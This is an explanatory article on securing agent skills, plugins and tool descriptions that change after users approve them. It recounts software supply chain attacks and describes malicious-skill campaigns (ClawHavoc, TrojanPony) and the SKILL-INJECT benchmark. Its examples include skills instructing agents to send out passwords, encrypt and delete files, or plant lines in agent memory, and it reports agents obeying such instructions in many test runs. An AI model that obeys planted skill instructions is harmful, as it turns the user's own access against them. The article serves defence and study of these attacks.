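# Securing remotely updated instructions and skills for AI agents

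## What are agent skills and plugins, and how do their instructions get updated?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing code. Users can write their own skills or install other people's from public catalogues. The publisher can still edit a skill after users install it, and an agent that loads the edited text will follow it with whatever access its user has granted, such as to files, passwords, email or company systems. Even if the user read and approved the original skill, the agent may be following different text a week later. Software developers have built many defences against the same problem in ordinary programs, but the question of whether those defences also work for plain-English instructions is newer.

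### How an agent comes to follow a file

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called the harness, that lets it act. The model only produces text. The harness checks that text for requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. This loop repeats until the task ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work this way on the user's own computer.

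The context window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the contents of any file, web page or command result the agent has looked at, all as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page, but this training doesn't always work, and a model can still follow a sentence in a file as an instruction. Skills rely on this, because people install a skill so that the agent will follow its file. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits it by putting instructions where a model will read and follow them. An instruction channel is any path through which an agent receives text written elsewhere and treats it as instructions, and one agent usually has several.

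### What a skill contains

The smallest possible skill is a folder with one file in it, called SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, that file opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. Below them the author can write anything at all. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill for writing up meetings might look like this:

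```markdown
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns a meeting transcript into short minutes.
  Use when the user asks for minutes or a meeting summary.
---

List the decisions first, then the open questions.
Give each action item an owner and a date.
For board meetings, follow references/board-style.md.
To count speaking time, run scripts/speaking_time.py.
```

The agent loads the skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window, which takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the user then asks for minutes, the model matches the request to the description and opens the file, which adds the four lines of instructions to the context. The agent opens the style document only for a board meeting. The script doesn't have to enter the context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for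 the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill with a Python program that extracts form fields, which the agent can run without reading either the program or the PDF.

So the model reads a skill's description in every session, even if nobody uses the skill, while a script may run without the model ever reading its contents. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the commands run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. The model reads SKILL.md on every invocation, so a change to the file on disk can take effect the next time the agent uses the skill.

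Skill text also gets privileges that most of what an agent reads does not. The Agent Skills guide for agent developers recommends keeping skill instructions in the context when the harness trims a long conversation, and letting the model open a skill's bundled files without asking the user each time. Both suggestions make skills work more smoothly, but they also mean that a bad instruction, once loaded, stays for the whole session and that the user sees fewer permission prompts.

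### Origin and spread of the format

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025. Claude Code handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedures that real business tasks need, and a folder of instructions was an easy way to supply them. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for competing agents. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, a blog post from the same week, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

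On 22 October 2026 Anthropic transferred the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had adopted the format by then, and gives totals of 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Those totals come from a single registry, skills.sh, according to Jones's *Agent Skills* on the foundation's site. (A registry, or marketplace, is a catalogue from which people install skills or plugins.) Vercel (2026), which runs skills.sh, had reported 69,000 skills and 2 million installations in February. One person can install many skills on several machines, so installations don't measure the number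 of users, but a rise of that size in eight months leaves little doubt that use is growing.

The specification's omissions matter more for security than what it includes. Its optional fields cover the licence, system requirements, pre-approved tools and free-form metadata. A version number appears only as an example of that metadata, and the specification has no field for a fingerprint of the contents, a signature or an update address. Each agent's installing software therefore follows its own rules for versions, fingerprints, signatures and updates. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap for the foundation that includes versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

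### Plugins, rule files and tool descriptions

A plugin is an installable bundle that may hold skills together with commands, scripts and connections to outside tools. In Claude Code it may also hold hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. In an August 2026 guide for plugin maintainers, Red Hat singles out the hooks that run at the start of every session, before the user types anything. The model plays no part in running them. So installing a plugin can change what the computer does as well as what the agent reads, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that plugins can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges.

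Rule files come with a software project instead of being installed separately. One example is AGENTS.md, which gives guidance to coding agents. ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'* quotes the foundation's description of it as a consistent source of "project-specific guidance". According to Metavert's *SKILL.md*, the instructions in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's equivalent file, always apply, whereas a skill provides expertise for a particular situation. Anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can rewrite its rule file.

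Tool descriptions reach the agent from a running server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases or email. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) now hosts it alongside AGENTS.md and Agent Skills. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. Each server offers tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model treats the description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model. The server's operator can also rewrite the description without changing any files on the user's machine.

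### The path from author to context

Most skills start out in a repository, a folder whose history the version control system Git records. Git saves each snapshot of the folder as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so changing even one character produces a different hash. A branch is a name that moves to the newest commit. A tag is a name for a particular release, but people with enough rights over the repository can move it to a different commit.

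Anyone who can write to the repository controls the text at this stage, including the author, any co-maintainers, and anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. At the next stage, the registry's operator controls which names the catalogue lists and where each one leads. The basic install command in Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, specifies an owner and a repository but no version. Claude Code's marketplaces are files in a repository, and Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that the catalogue and the plugins it lists can live in different repositories, in which case two separate groups can change what a user receives. The registry stage can also be skipped. specification.website's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft convention under which any website can publish an index of its own skills, with a hash for each.

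The installing software fetches the files and normally copies them to a local folder, and the harness and the model then bring the text into the context as described above. The user decides whether to install and what access the agent has, but has to trust everything upstream. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the assumption that, at the install step, the developer trusts the registry to serve the requested skill under the correct name and version.

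Pins and signatures can replace some of that trust with a check. A pin restricts the software to installing one exact version, named by its hash or commit. A signature shows cryptographically that the holder of a given key approved an exact set of bytes. Red Hat's guide says that Claude Code's marketplace has no version pinning and no content hashes, but Anthropic's current documentation describes both. A catalogue entry can name an exact commit, or it can give the hash of a zip file, in which case Claude Code refuses a download that does not match. Anthropic's community marketplace pins every plugin to a commit. Pins are optional elsewhere, and Red Hat's description still fits any plugin that lacks one. The catalogue itself can follow a branch or a tag but not a fixed commit, so the people who edit the catalogue can also change the pins in it.

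### Four ways the text can change

In a manual reinstall, the user runs the install command again, which, without a pin, fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. The user knows that an update has happened but may not know what changed. Version numbers are of limited help. If the author of a Claude Code plugin declares a version, users receive updates only when that number changes, but the author chooses when to change it, and nothing ties the number to particular contents.

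Some agents can download updates automatically. Claude Code checks for new versions within ten minutes of a session starting and downloads them, but the running session keeps using the old ones. Claude Code then prompts the user to reload. If the user doesn't, the new text loads at the next launch. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. Augment Code's agent Auggie updates all installed marketplaces at startup by default. It announces successful updates but only logs failed ones, so a user may not notice that updates have stopped arriving. In companies, an administrator can sometimes control automatic updates. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) announced such a setting for Copilot in August.

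A live reference is a link inside an approved skill to content that the agent fetches each time it runs. Whenever the owner of the linked page edits it, the agent reads new instructions. The installed files don't change, so their hash still matches and the pin still holds. In its original 2025 article, Anthropic advised users to look out for skills that send the agent to untrusted network sources.

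A scheduled fetch is a standing order for the agent to download an instruction file at set intervals and follow it. The agent then takes in new instructions even when the user has not asked it for anything. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made this practice widely known.

| How the text changes | Who can change it | When the user learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reinstall | People with write access to the repository or the catalogue | At once, since the user starts it |
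| Automatic update, Claude Code | The same people | After the new files are on disk |
| Automatic update, Auggie | The same people | After a successful update; never after a failed one |
| Live reference | Whoever controls the linked page | Normally never |
| Scheduled fetch | Whoever controls the server | Normally only when setting it up |
| MCP tool description | The server's operator | Depends on the agent's software |

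Security writers call it a "rug pull" when someone uses one of these routes to replace content that a user or reviewer has already accepted. The plainer term "change after approval" also covers honest updates, which are surely the great majority.

### How much skills change in practice

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub projects active between September 2025 and April 2026 and found 296,051 candidate skill files. Removing duplicates and files with three or fewer commits left 84,200 skills with 750,898 related commits, or about nine per skill. Although this filter favours skills that people edit, most of the remaining skills had seen little maintenance. Frequent edits clustered in a small group of complex skills, each tied to a particular software project and needing updates as that project changes. Freezing the text of skills would therefore probably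 affect most users little, but it would cause problems for the skills that teams depend on for daily work.

Developers also adapt the skills they copy to fit their own projects. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) compared 18,463 skills from skills.sh with 23,199 that developers kept in their own repositories, and traced 3,709 cases of reuse between the two. Edits to the copied skills added text far more often than they removed it, so a reviewer cannot treat an extra paragraph in an update as suspicious in itself.

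## How have attackers compromised ordinary software updates and packages?

Attackers hijacked updates to ordinary software years before anyone published an agent skill. In a supply chain attack, the attacker changes a program somewhere between its author and its users, and the normal update process delivers the changed version. Before accepting an update, the installing software usually checks, for example, whether the publisher had permission to release it or whether the file has a valid signature. Six attacks between 2018 and 2026 struck at different points between author and user. In five of them, the malicious update passed checks that were working as designed.

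### event-stream, 2018: the attacker becomes the maintainer

event-stream is a small JavaScript library for handling streams of data. In 2018 developers downloaded it about two million times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, reconstructed how it turned malicious. That August or early September, a GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help maintain the library and to add a feature that someone had asked about three years before. The library's creator, who had written more than 450 npm packages, agreed and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights. The new maintainer made a few harmless improvements. Then, on 9 September, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which meant that npm would fetch the two together.

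At that point flatmap-stream was harmless too. The malicious code arrived on 5 October, in version 0.1.1. event-stream's dependency settings allowed any compatible version of flatmap-stream, so npm supplied the new release. Many projects had similarly loose settings for event-stream itself and received the malicious code without any change to their own code. npm requires a publisher to hold rights to the package, and right9ctrl held them. Reading the source on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code, which was only in the copy on npm.

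The target was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The attacker encrypted the harmful part of the code with the description of Copay's package as the key, so it did nothing in any other project. Inside Copay, it stole the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), Copay's developers first said no affected build had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

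The malicious code called an outdated encryption function, and on 29 October a developer reported the resulting warning message. Nobody suspected an attack for another three weeks. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the bad version appeared. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* gives 2.5 months and 8 million downloads, but it counts from the day right9ctrl added the dependency, which was not yet malicious. Very few of those downloads can have ended up in a Copay build, so far fewer than 8 million people were at risk of theft.

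### Shai-Hulud, 2025: stolen logins at scale

The event-stream attacker had to win over one maintainer personally, but Shai-Hulud took over developers' accounts automatically. Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, and it spread through npm in September 2025. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces its start to the package @ctrl/tinycolor.

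Once the malware ran on a developer's machine, it searched for access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in to services such as GitHub or Amazon's cloud. It sent them to the attacker and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository, where other criminals could find them. Then it logged in to npm as the developer, inserted itself into other packages and published new versions. If other developers installed those versions, the malware could spread to their packages too.

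npm checked each login, and the logins were genuine. A user who looked up the package's author would have found a real developer with an honest record. This is a problem for any advice to install only from authors one trusts, since the worm published under exactly those authors' names.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts over 500 compromised packages. CSA Singapore's notice of the same date counts over 180, probably from an earlier tally. Neither agency estimates how many machines the worm reached. CISA told organisations to go back to releases from before 16 September, which suggests the outbreak began around then, but it is less clear when it ended. In late November, WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a notice from Western Australia's government security centre, passed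 on reports of an evolved and destructive version. This version also spread through stolen maintainer accounts, and it ran during installation.

### Trivy, March 2026: old version labels, new code

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known security flaws in software. Many projects run it through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub's automated build service. A project's workflow file names the step and a version tag, and GitHub runs whatever commit the tag points to when the workflow runs.

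On 19 March 2026, attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a companion step, setup-trivy, according to the maintainers' advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). They also published a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4. Projects that had named the same version of trivy-action for years now ran different code, although nothing in their own files had changed. That code collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

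Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers disguised the malicious commit behind each tag by copying the original commit's author, dates and message. Anyone skimming the history would have seen a familiar entry. A closer look would have shown that GitHub had signed the original commits but not the forgeries, and that a commit dated 2021 descended from one made in March 2026. These discrepancies raised no alarm because a workflow that names a tag runs whatever the tag points to.

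The break-in had begun in late February, when the attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal a privileged token. The Trivy team announced that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The maintainers think the attackers may have used a token that still worked to read the new ones. The malicious scanner was available for about three hours, setup-trivy for four and trivy-action for twelve. Three days later the attackers used other stolen credentials to put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged software, where they were available for about ten hours. SecuriTricks' *Widespread GitHub Actions Tag Compromise Exposes CI/CD Secrets* (2026) lists over 10,000 workflow files as potentially affected, based on a count of files that refer to trivy-action. Only those that ran with a moved tag during the twelve hours were exposed, and nobody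 has published that number.

One trivy-action tag, 0.35.0, stayed clean. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable releases feature, which the team had turned on two weeks earlier to lock new releases against change. Aqua's post gives the same explanation, but elsewhere says the tag already pointed to the commit that the attackers were using as their base, so they had little to gain by moving it. Aqua also found that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them. If so, the badge means that a release can't be changed from now on, but someone may have changed it before it was locked.

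Most projects that pinned an exact commit instead of a tag escaped. The exceptions had pinned a trivy-action commit from before 9 April 2025. Those older commits fetched setup-trivy without pinning it, so during the four hours when setup-trivy was compromised, these projects ran a malicious setup-trivy inside a safe trivy-action. A pinned skill has the same gap if it refers to outside content that can change.

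### SolarWinds, 2020: clean source, bad build

Most commercial software goes through a build, in which a compiler turns developers' source code into a program that computers can run. SolarWinds sold Orion, a set of network management tools used by many large companies and much of the US federal government. According to the company's timeline, summarised by Krebs on Security (2021), attackers entered its development systems on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could slip code into Orion.

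The attackers hid a program on a build server. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes how it worked. The program checked every second whether an Orion build was under way. During a build, it replaced a single source file with a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attackers. It restored the original file when the build finished, so developers who later opened the source code saw only what they had written. A failed build would have led developers to look for the cause, so the program replaced the file only if its hash matched the expected one. The attackers also switched off compiler warnings around the lines they added.

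SolarWinds then signed the finished product like any other release. The signature was valid, but it could not show customers that the program matched its source code. The Hacker News (2021) reports early evidence that the attackers had also compromised the signing systems by October 2019. They had little need to, because their code was already in the program when SolarWinds signed it. Rebuilding Orion from the clean source on another machine, however, would have produced a different program.

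The SolarWinds breach lasted about fifteen months, from the first intrusion to its disclosure in December 2020. The headline of Vumetric's *SolarWinds malware was sneaked out of the firm's Orion build environment* (2021) dates the malware's removal to six months before anyone noticed it, so for much of the breach there was little left to find on the build server. SC Media reports that SolarWinds identified two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers used follow-up malware on only a few hundred of the customers who received the backdoor.

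### LiteLLM, March 2026: straight to the registry

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from different companies through one interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include it, so people can have it installed without choosing it. On 24 March, five days after the attackers moved Trivy's tags, someone uploaded two malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy as a security check, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a publishing token exposed through the compromised Trivy.

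LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the official release process and uploaded directly to the PyPI registry, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, this attacker did not need to touch the build, because a token is enough to publish on PyPI and nothing forced the upload to match the source. The malware stole passwords and keys. In one version of the package it ran only if a program loaded the affected file, but in the other, installing the package was enough, as Willison explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

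A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes how the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI. When users tried to discuss it on GitHub, the owner's account closed the thread as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers also controlled the owner's accounts.

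LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. Users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times while they were available.

PyPI used this number to estimate what share of installations accept whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which comes to roughly 260,000 in 152 minutes. 119,000 is about 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%. The estimate assumes that installations ran at their average weekly rate during the attack. Trend Micro reports 3.4 million downloads in a single day, and at that rate the share would be closer to a third. Even a third would mean that many machines run new code within hours of its release,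 before anyone has had time to look at it. LiteLLM's official container image, which specified exact versions of its dependencies, was unaffected.

On 27 March the same campaign hit telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, and its malicious versions stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI now recommends that developers set their installers to ignore very recent releases, for example those less than three days old. This would have kept out the bad versions of both packages, but not the malicious version of event-stream, which remained available for weeks. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, and it depends on somebody else installing the new version early and noticing the problem.

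### Notepad++, 2025: a different answer for chosen users

Attackers broke into the rented server that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows. The editor's updater gets the download address for the newest version from that site. The attackers redirected selected users' requests to their own servers, which supplied a malicious download. They did not change the editor's source code or official releases. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces the developer's statement of 2 February 2026 and the hosting company's findings.

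The updater did not properly verify that downloaded files came from the Notepad++ project. The project had been signing its installers with a certificate from a commercial authority since version 8.8.7, but the updater did not require a valid signature and certificate until version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025. Until then, a user sent to the wrong server could run the attackers' program even though the real installer was signed. The project has since started signing the website's response as well, and the updater is due to enforce that check from version 8.9.2.

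The developer estimates that the attack lasted from June to 2 December 2025. Routine maintenance on 2 September locked the attackers out of the server, but they had already taken credentials for the hosting company's internal services, and these may have let them keep redirecting traffic for three more months. A security expert who worked on the case thinks the attack stopped earlier, on 10 November.

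Very few people received the malicious Notepad++ update. Kaspersky found about a dozen targeted machines between July and October, belonging to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial firm in El Salvador, an IT provider in Vietnam and individuals in three countries. The real number is probably higher, because Kaspersky can only see computers that run its own products. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations with interests in East Asia. Several researchers suspect a Chinese state-sponsored group. Targeting so few people also helped the attackers avoid detection, since nearly everyone else got the real update and saw nothing odd. Someone controlling a server that sends instructions to agents could single out users in the same way.

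### Where each attack broke the chain

Most of the attacks needed more than one weakness. Four of the six depended on publishing or repository rights that the attacker had stolen or persuaded a maintainer to hand over. In those cases, the registry checked whether the account had permission, which did not reveal that an attacker was using it. The table separates six links: the author's account, the source code with its tags, the build, the registry, delivery over the network, and the software that installs the update. A dash means the investigators reported no failure at that link.

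| Link | event-stream | Shai-Hulud | Trivy | SolarWinds | LiteLLM | Notepad++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author account | Maintainer gave the attacker publishing rights | Worm stole tokens | Attackers kept stolen credentials | – | Attackers stole a token | – |
| Source | Attacker added a bad dependency | – | Attackers moved tags | – | – | – |
| Build | – | – | Release system built a malicious version | Malware swapped a source file | – | – |
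| Registry | Accepted code missing from GitHub | Accepted stolen logins | Docker Hub accepted versions with no matching release | – | Accepted an upload that did not match the source | – |
| Delivery | – | – | – | – | – | Attackers redirected chosen users |
| Installing software | Took any compatible version | Took new versions unless pinned | Followed moved tags | – | Took the newest version unless pinned | Did not properly verify the installer |

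## What can a malicious instruction file make an agent do?

In each of the attacks on ordinary software described so far, the attacker had to get malicious code onto the victim's machine. With an agent, a few sentences of English can be enough, because the agent already has tools for reading files, running commands and contacting websites. An attacker can use a malicious skill to direct those tools, stealing what the agent can read, changing what it can write, and sometimes leaving instructions that remain after the skill is removed.

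### Why the attack works without a software flaw

Developers can stop a conventional attack by fixing the bug it exploits, but when an agent follows a malicious skill, there may be no bug to fix, because agents are supposed to follow skills. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a malicious skill can also make the agent act through its logged-in sessions. If a user has connected the agent to a work email account, for example, the mail server receives what looks like a normal request from that user.

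*SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage a malicious skill can do depends on the agent's access, whether it must ask before acting, and any sandbox around it. Unit 42 says that installing a malicious skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity. This is true of an agent with no restrictions, but many agents have less access than their users or must ask before acting.

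The usual defences against prompt injection don't fit skills well. They try to separate instructions from data, so that the model doesn't obey instructions it reads in an email or a web page. But *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) explains that a skill is all instructions. The model can't ignore them all without making the skill useless, so it has to work out which ones are malicious.

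Even a careful human reader can struggle to tell whether an instruction is malicious. In one test case, a skill for making presentations includes, among its design tips, an instruction to back up every edited file to "our central server". Nothing in the file shows who owns that server. If the company does, the backup is good practice, but if an attacker does, the agent hands over every presentation it edits.

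### Text, scripts and persuasion

A malicious skill can do damage through text that directs the agent, a script that the skill runs, or text that persuades the user to install something. Attackers can also combine these routes.

A malicious instruction file can do harm without including a program. It can instruct the agent to read a file of passwords and send the contents somewhere, perhaps describing this as a backup or a diagnostic check. It can also instruct the agent to damage files. Another of the test cases by Schmotz and colleagues hides a ransomware attack in a skill for Python programming. A guideline about "data security" instructs the agent to lock the user's documents, send the passwords to the attacker and delete the originals.

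Attackers have used malicious instructions outside the laboratory. Pillar Security investigated a campaign by hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that appeared in February 2026. The campaign used a natural-language prompt to direct developers' own AI assistants to do the attacker's work, and it also exploited badly configured build services.

Scripts can steal the same passwords and damage the same files, and an agent can run one without reading it. The text in SKILL.md only has to give a plausible reason for running the script, so a reviewer who reads only that file will find nothing wrong.

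An attacker can use a skill file to persuade the user to install malware, in which case the agent itself may do nothing harmful. The file lists an extra program as a requirement, the agent passes this on, and the user installs the program. The malware then runs outside the agent with the user's own permissions, so limits on what the agent may do don't stop it.

All three routes can also change what the agent does in later sessions. Some agents keep a memory, a set of notes that the harness saves and loads into the context window next time. A malicious skill can tell the agent to add a line to these notes. If the notes are ordinary files, a script or an installed program can add the line without involving the model. Deleting the skill does not delete the line, so the agent may keep following it.

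A project's configuration files can also keep an attack going. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes Hades, a worm from the same family as Shai-Hulud, the npm worm of 2025. Using one stolen GitHub token, Hades writes configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and the code editor VS Code into every repository the victim can change. When a developer opens a copy of one of these repositories, the files can start a program that steals credentials, in several cases without the developer's approval. The worm had reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026. Like compromised agent memory, these files bring the attacker back at the start of a new session, and they also spread to colleagues.

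### ClawHavoc: fake requirements on ClawHub

The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 relied mainly on persuasion. It targeted OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot), an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw users can install skills from a registry called ClawHub. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

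According to Secure Blink, the attackers uploaded their first malicious skills, at least 14 of them, on 27–29 January. By 1 February, a larger wave had brought the total across ClawHub and GitHub to more than 230. The skills posed as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools. Cryptocurrency tools suited the thieves because people who want them probably own cryptocurrency. A researcher at Koi Security, which exposed the campaign, gave solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro as examples of the names a user might see (The Hacker News, 2026).

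After the user installed such a skill, the agent told them that the skill needed another program to work. That program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent from its makers and which had previously spread through pirated Mac software. TrendAI's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Used to Distribute Atomic macOS Stealer* describes how skills of this kind use the agent as a "trusted intermediary", which reads the fake requirement in SKILL.md and presents it to the user as a normal setup step. Users may well agree to install a driver when their own assistant tells them to, though most would hesitate if the request came from a stranger's web page.

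A fake dialogue box then asked for the user's password. Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent company, reports that once the stealer had the password, it collected saved logins, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, entries from Apple's password store and documents from common folders. Unit 42 lists this research separately from Koi's, so some details may not apply to every ClawHavoc skill.

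Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub on 1 and 2 February and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to what looked like a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*). By 5 February, researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. In response to the first reports, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills. Many of the malicious skills stayed available after the first removals and had thousands of downloads. The downloads don't measure the number of victims, because a user also had to install the extra program.

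### TrojanPony: working copies with a hidden program

TrojanPony used bundled programs instead. The security company AIR described it on 26 November 2026 in "TrojanPony: A Live Skills Malware Campaign spreading in the wild". The campaign began in July, when the attacker started using GitHub to publish copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The attacker presented some of the copies as improved versions. Zahn notes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals apart from the malware, so a user who tried one had no reason to be suspicious.

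The attacker also made the copies look popular. Five of the campaign's repositories reached GitHub's trending list, with 2,482 stars between them (a star is GitHub's version of a "like"). One went from 175 to 567 stars in a week. AIR suspects that the attacker bought many of the stars or used stolen accounts to add them, but *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed this.

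Each fake skill contained a renamed copy of the real Notepad++ updater, which had a valid signature. The attacker had not compromised Notepad++ itself. But the updater loads part of its code from a separate file in the same folder, and the attacker had put a malicious file there. The signature was evidence of who made the updater but didn't cover that file. Unlike the 2025 attack on Notepad++, TrojanPony used the updater only as a legitimate-looking way to start other code.

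One copy ran the program during installation, and a plugin version did so in a hidden window with elevated privileges. The fake agents-council instead ran it every time the agent used the skill, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The malicious code set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain folders. It then installed MopsStealer, which survives restarts and downloads further components, including one that steals credentials.

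In November the campaign spread beyond fake skills. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to 20 repositories belonging to one real developer, including learning-cmake, which had about 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated job that sent passwords and keys from the developer's build service to a Telegram chat. As with Shai-Hulud, people who trusted the developer could receive the malware.

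AIR counted 487 affected public repositories on 26 November. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories for a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Repositories taken over from a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another GitHub account, so removing the account that first published the fake skills did not remove the copies. The 413 forks show how hard the malware is to clear up, but they don't represent 413 separate attacks. Nobody knows how many computers the campaign infected. At least one fake skill was still on skills.sh in late November, and three scanners had marked it as safe.

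*Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026) maps a much larger campaign that also used MopsStealer. The shared malware doesn't prove that the same people ran both.

An .exe or .dll file in a skill's folder is a strong warning sign, because few skills need a compiled Windows program. AIR advises anyone who ran one of the fake skills to reinstall Windows and change every password and token from a clean device.

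### How often agents obey

The two campaigns show what attackers have tried, but not how often agents follow malicious instructions. SKILL-INJECT was the first benchmark built to measure this. Schmotz and colleagues took 23 skills for jobs such as document editing, payments and healthcare, inserted harmful instructions, and gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills. In 76 of the 202 test cases, the instruction was obviously harmful, such as an order to delete all files. In the other 126, it could be right or wrong depending on the situation, like the backup to a central server. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each running several of its own company's models.

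The table gives results for obviously harmful instructions, which an agent should always refuse. The right-hand column shows how many instructions succeeded at least once when the researchers tried each one at five different places in the file.

| Model | Succeeded in a single run | Succeeded in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
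| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

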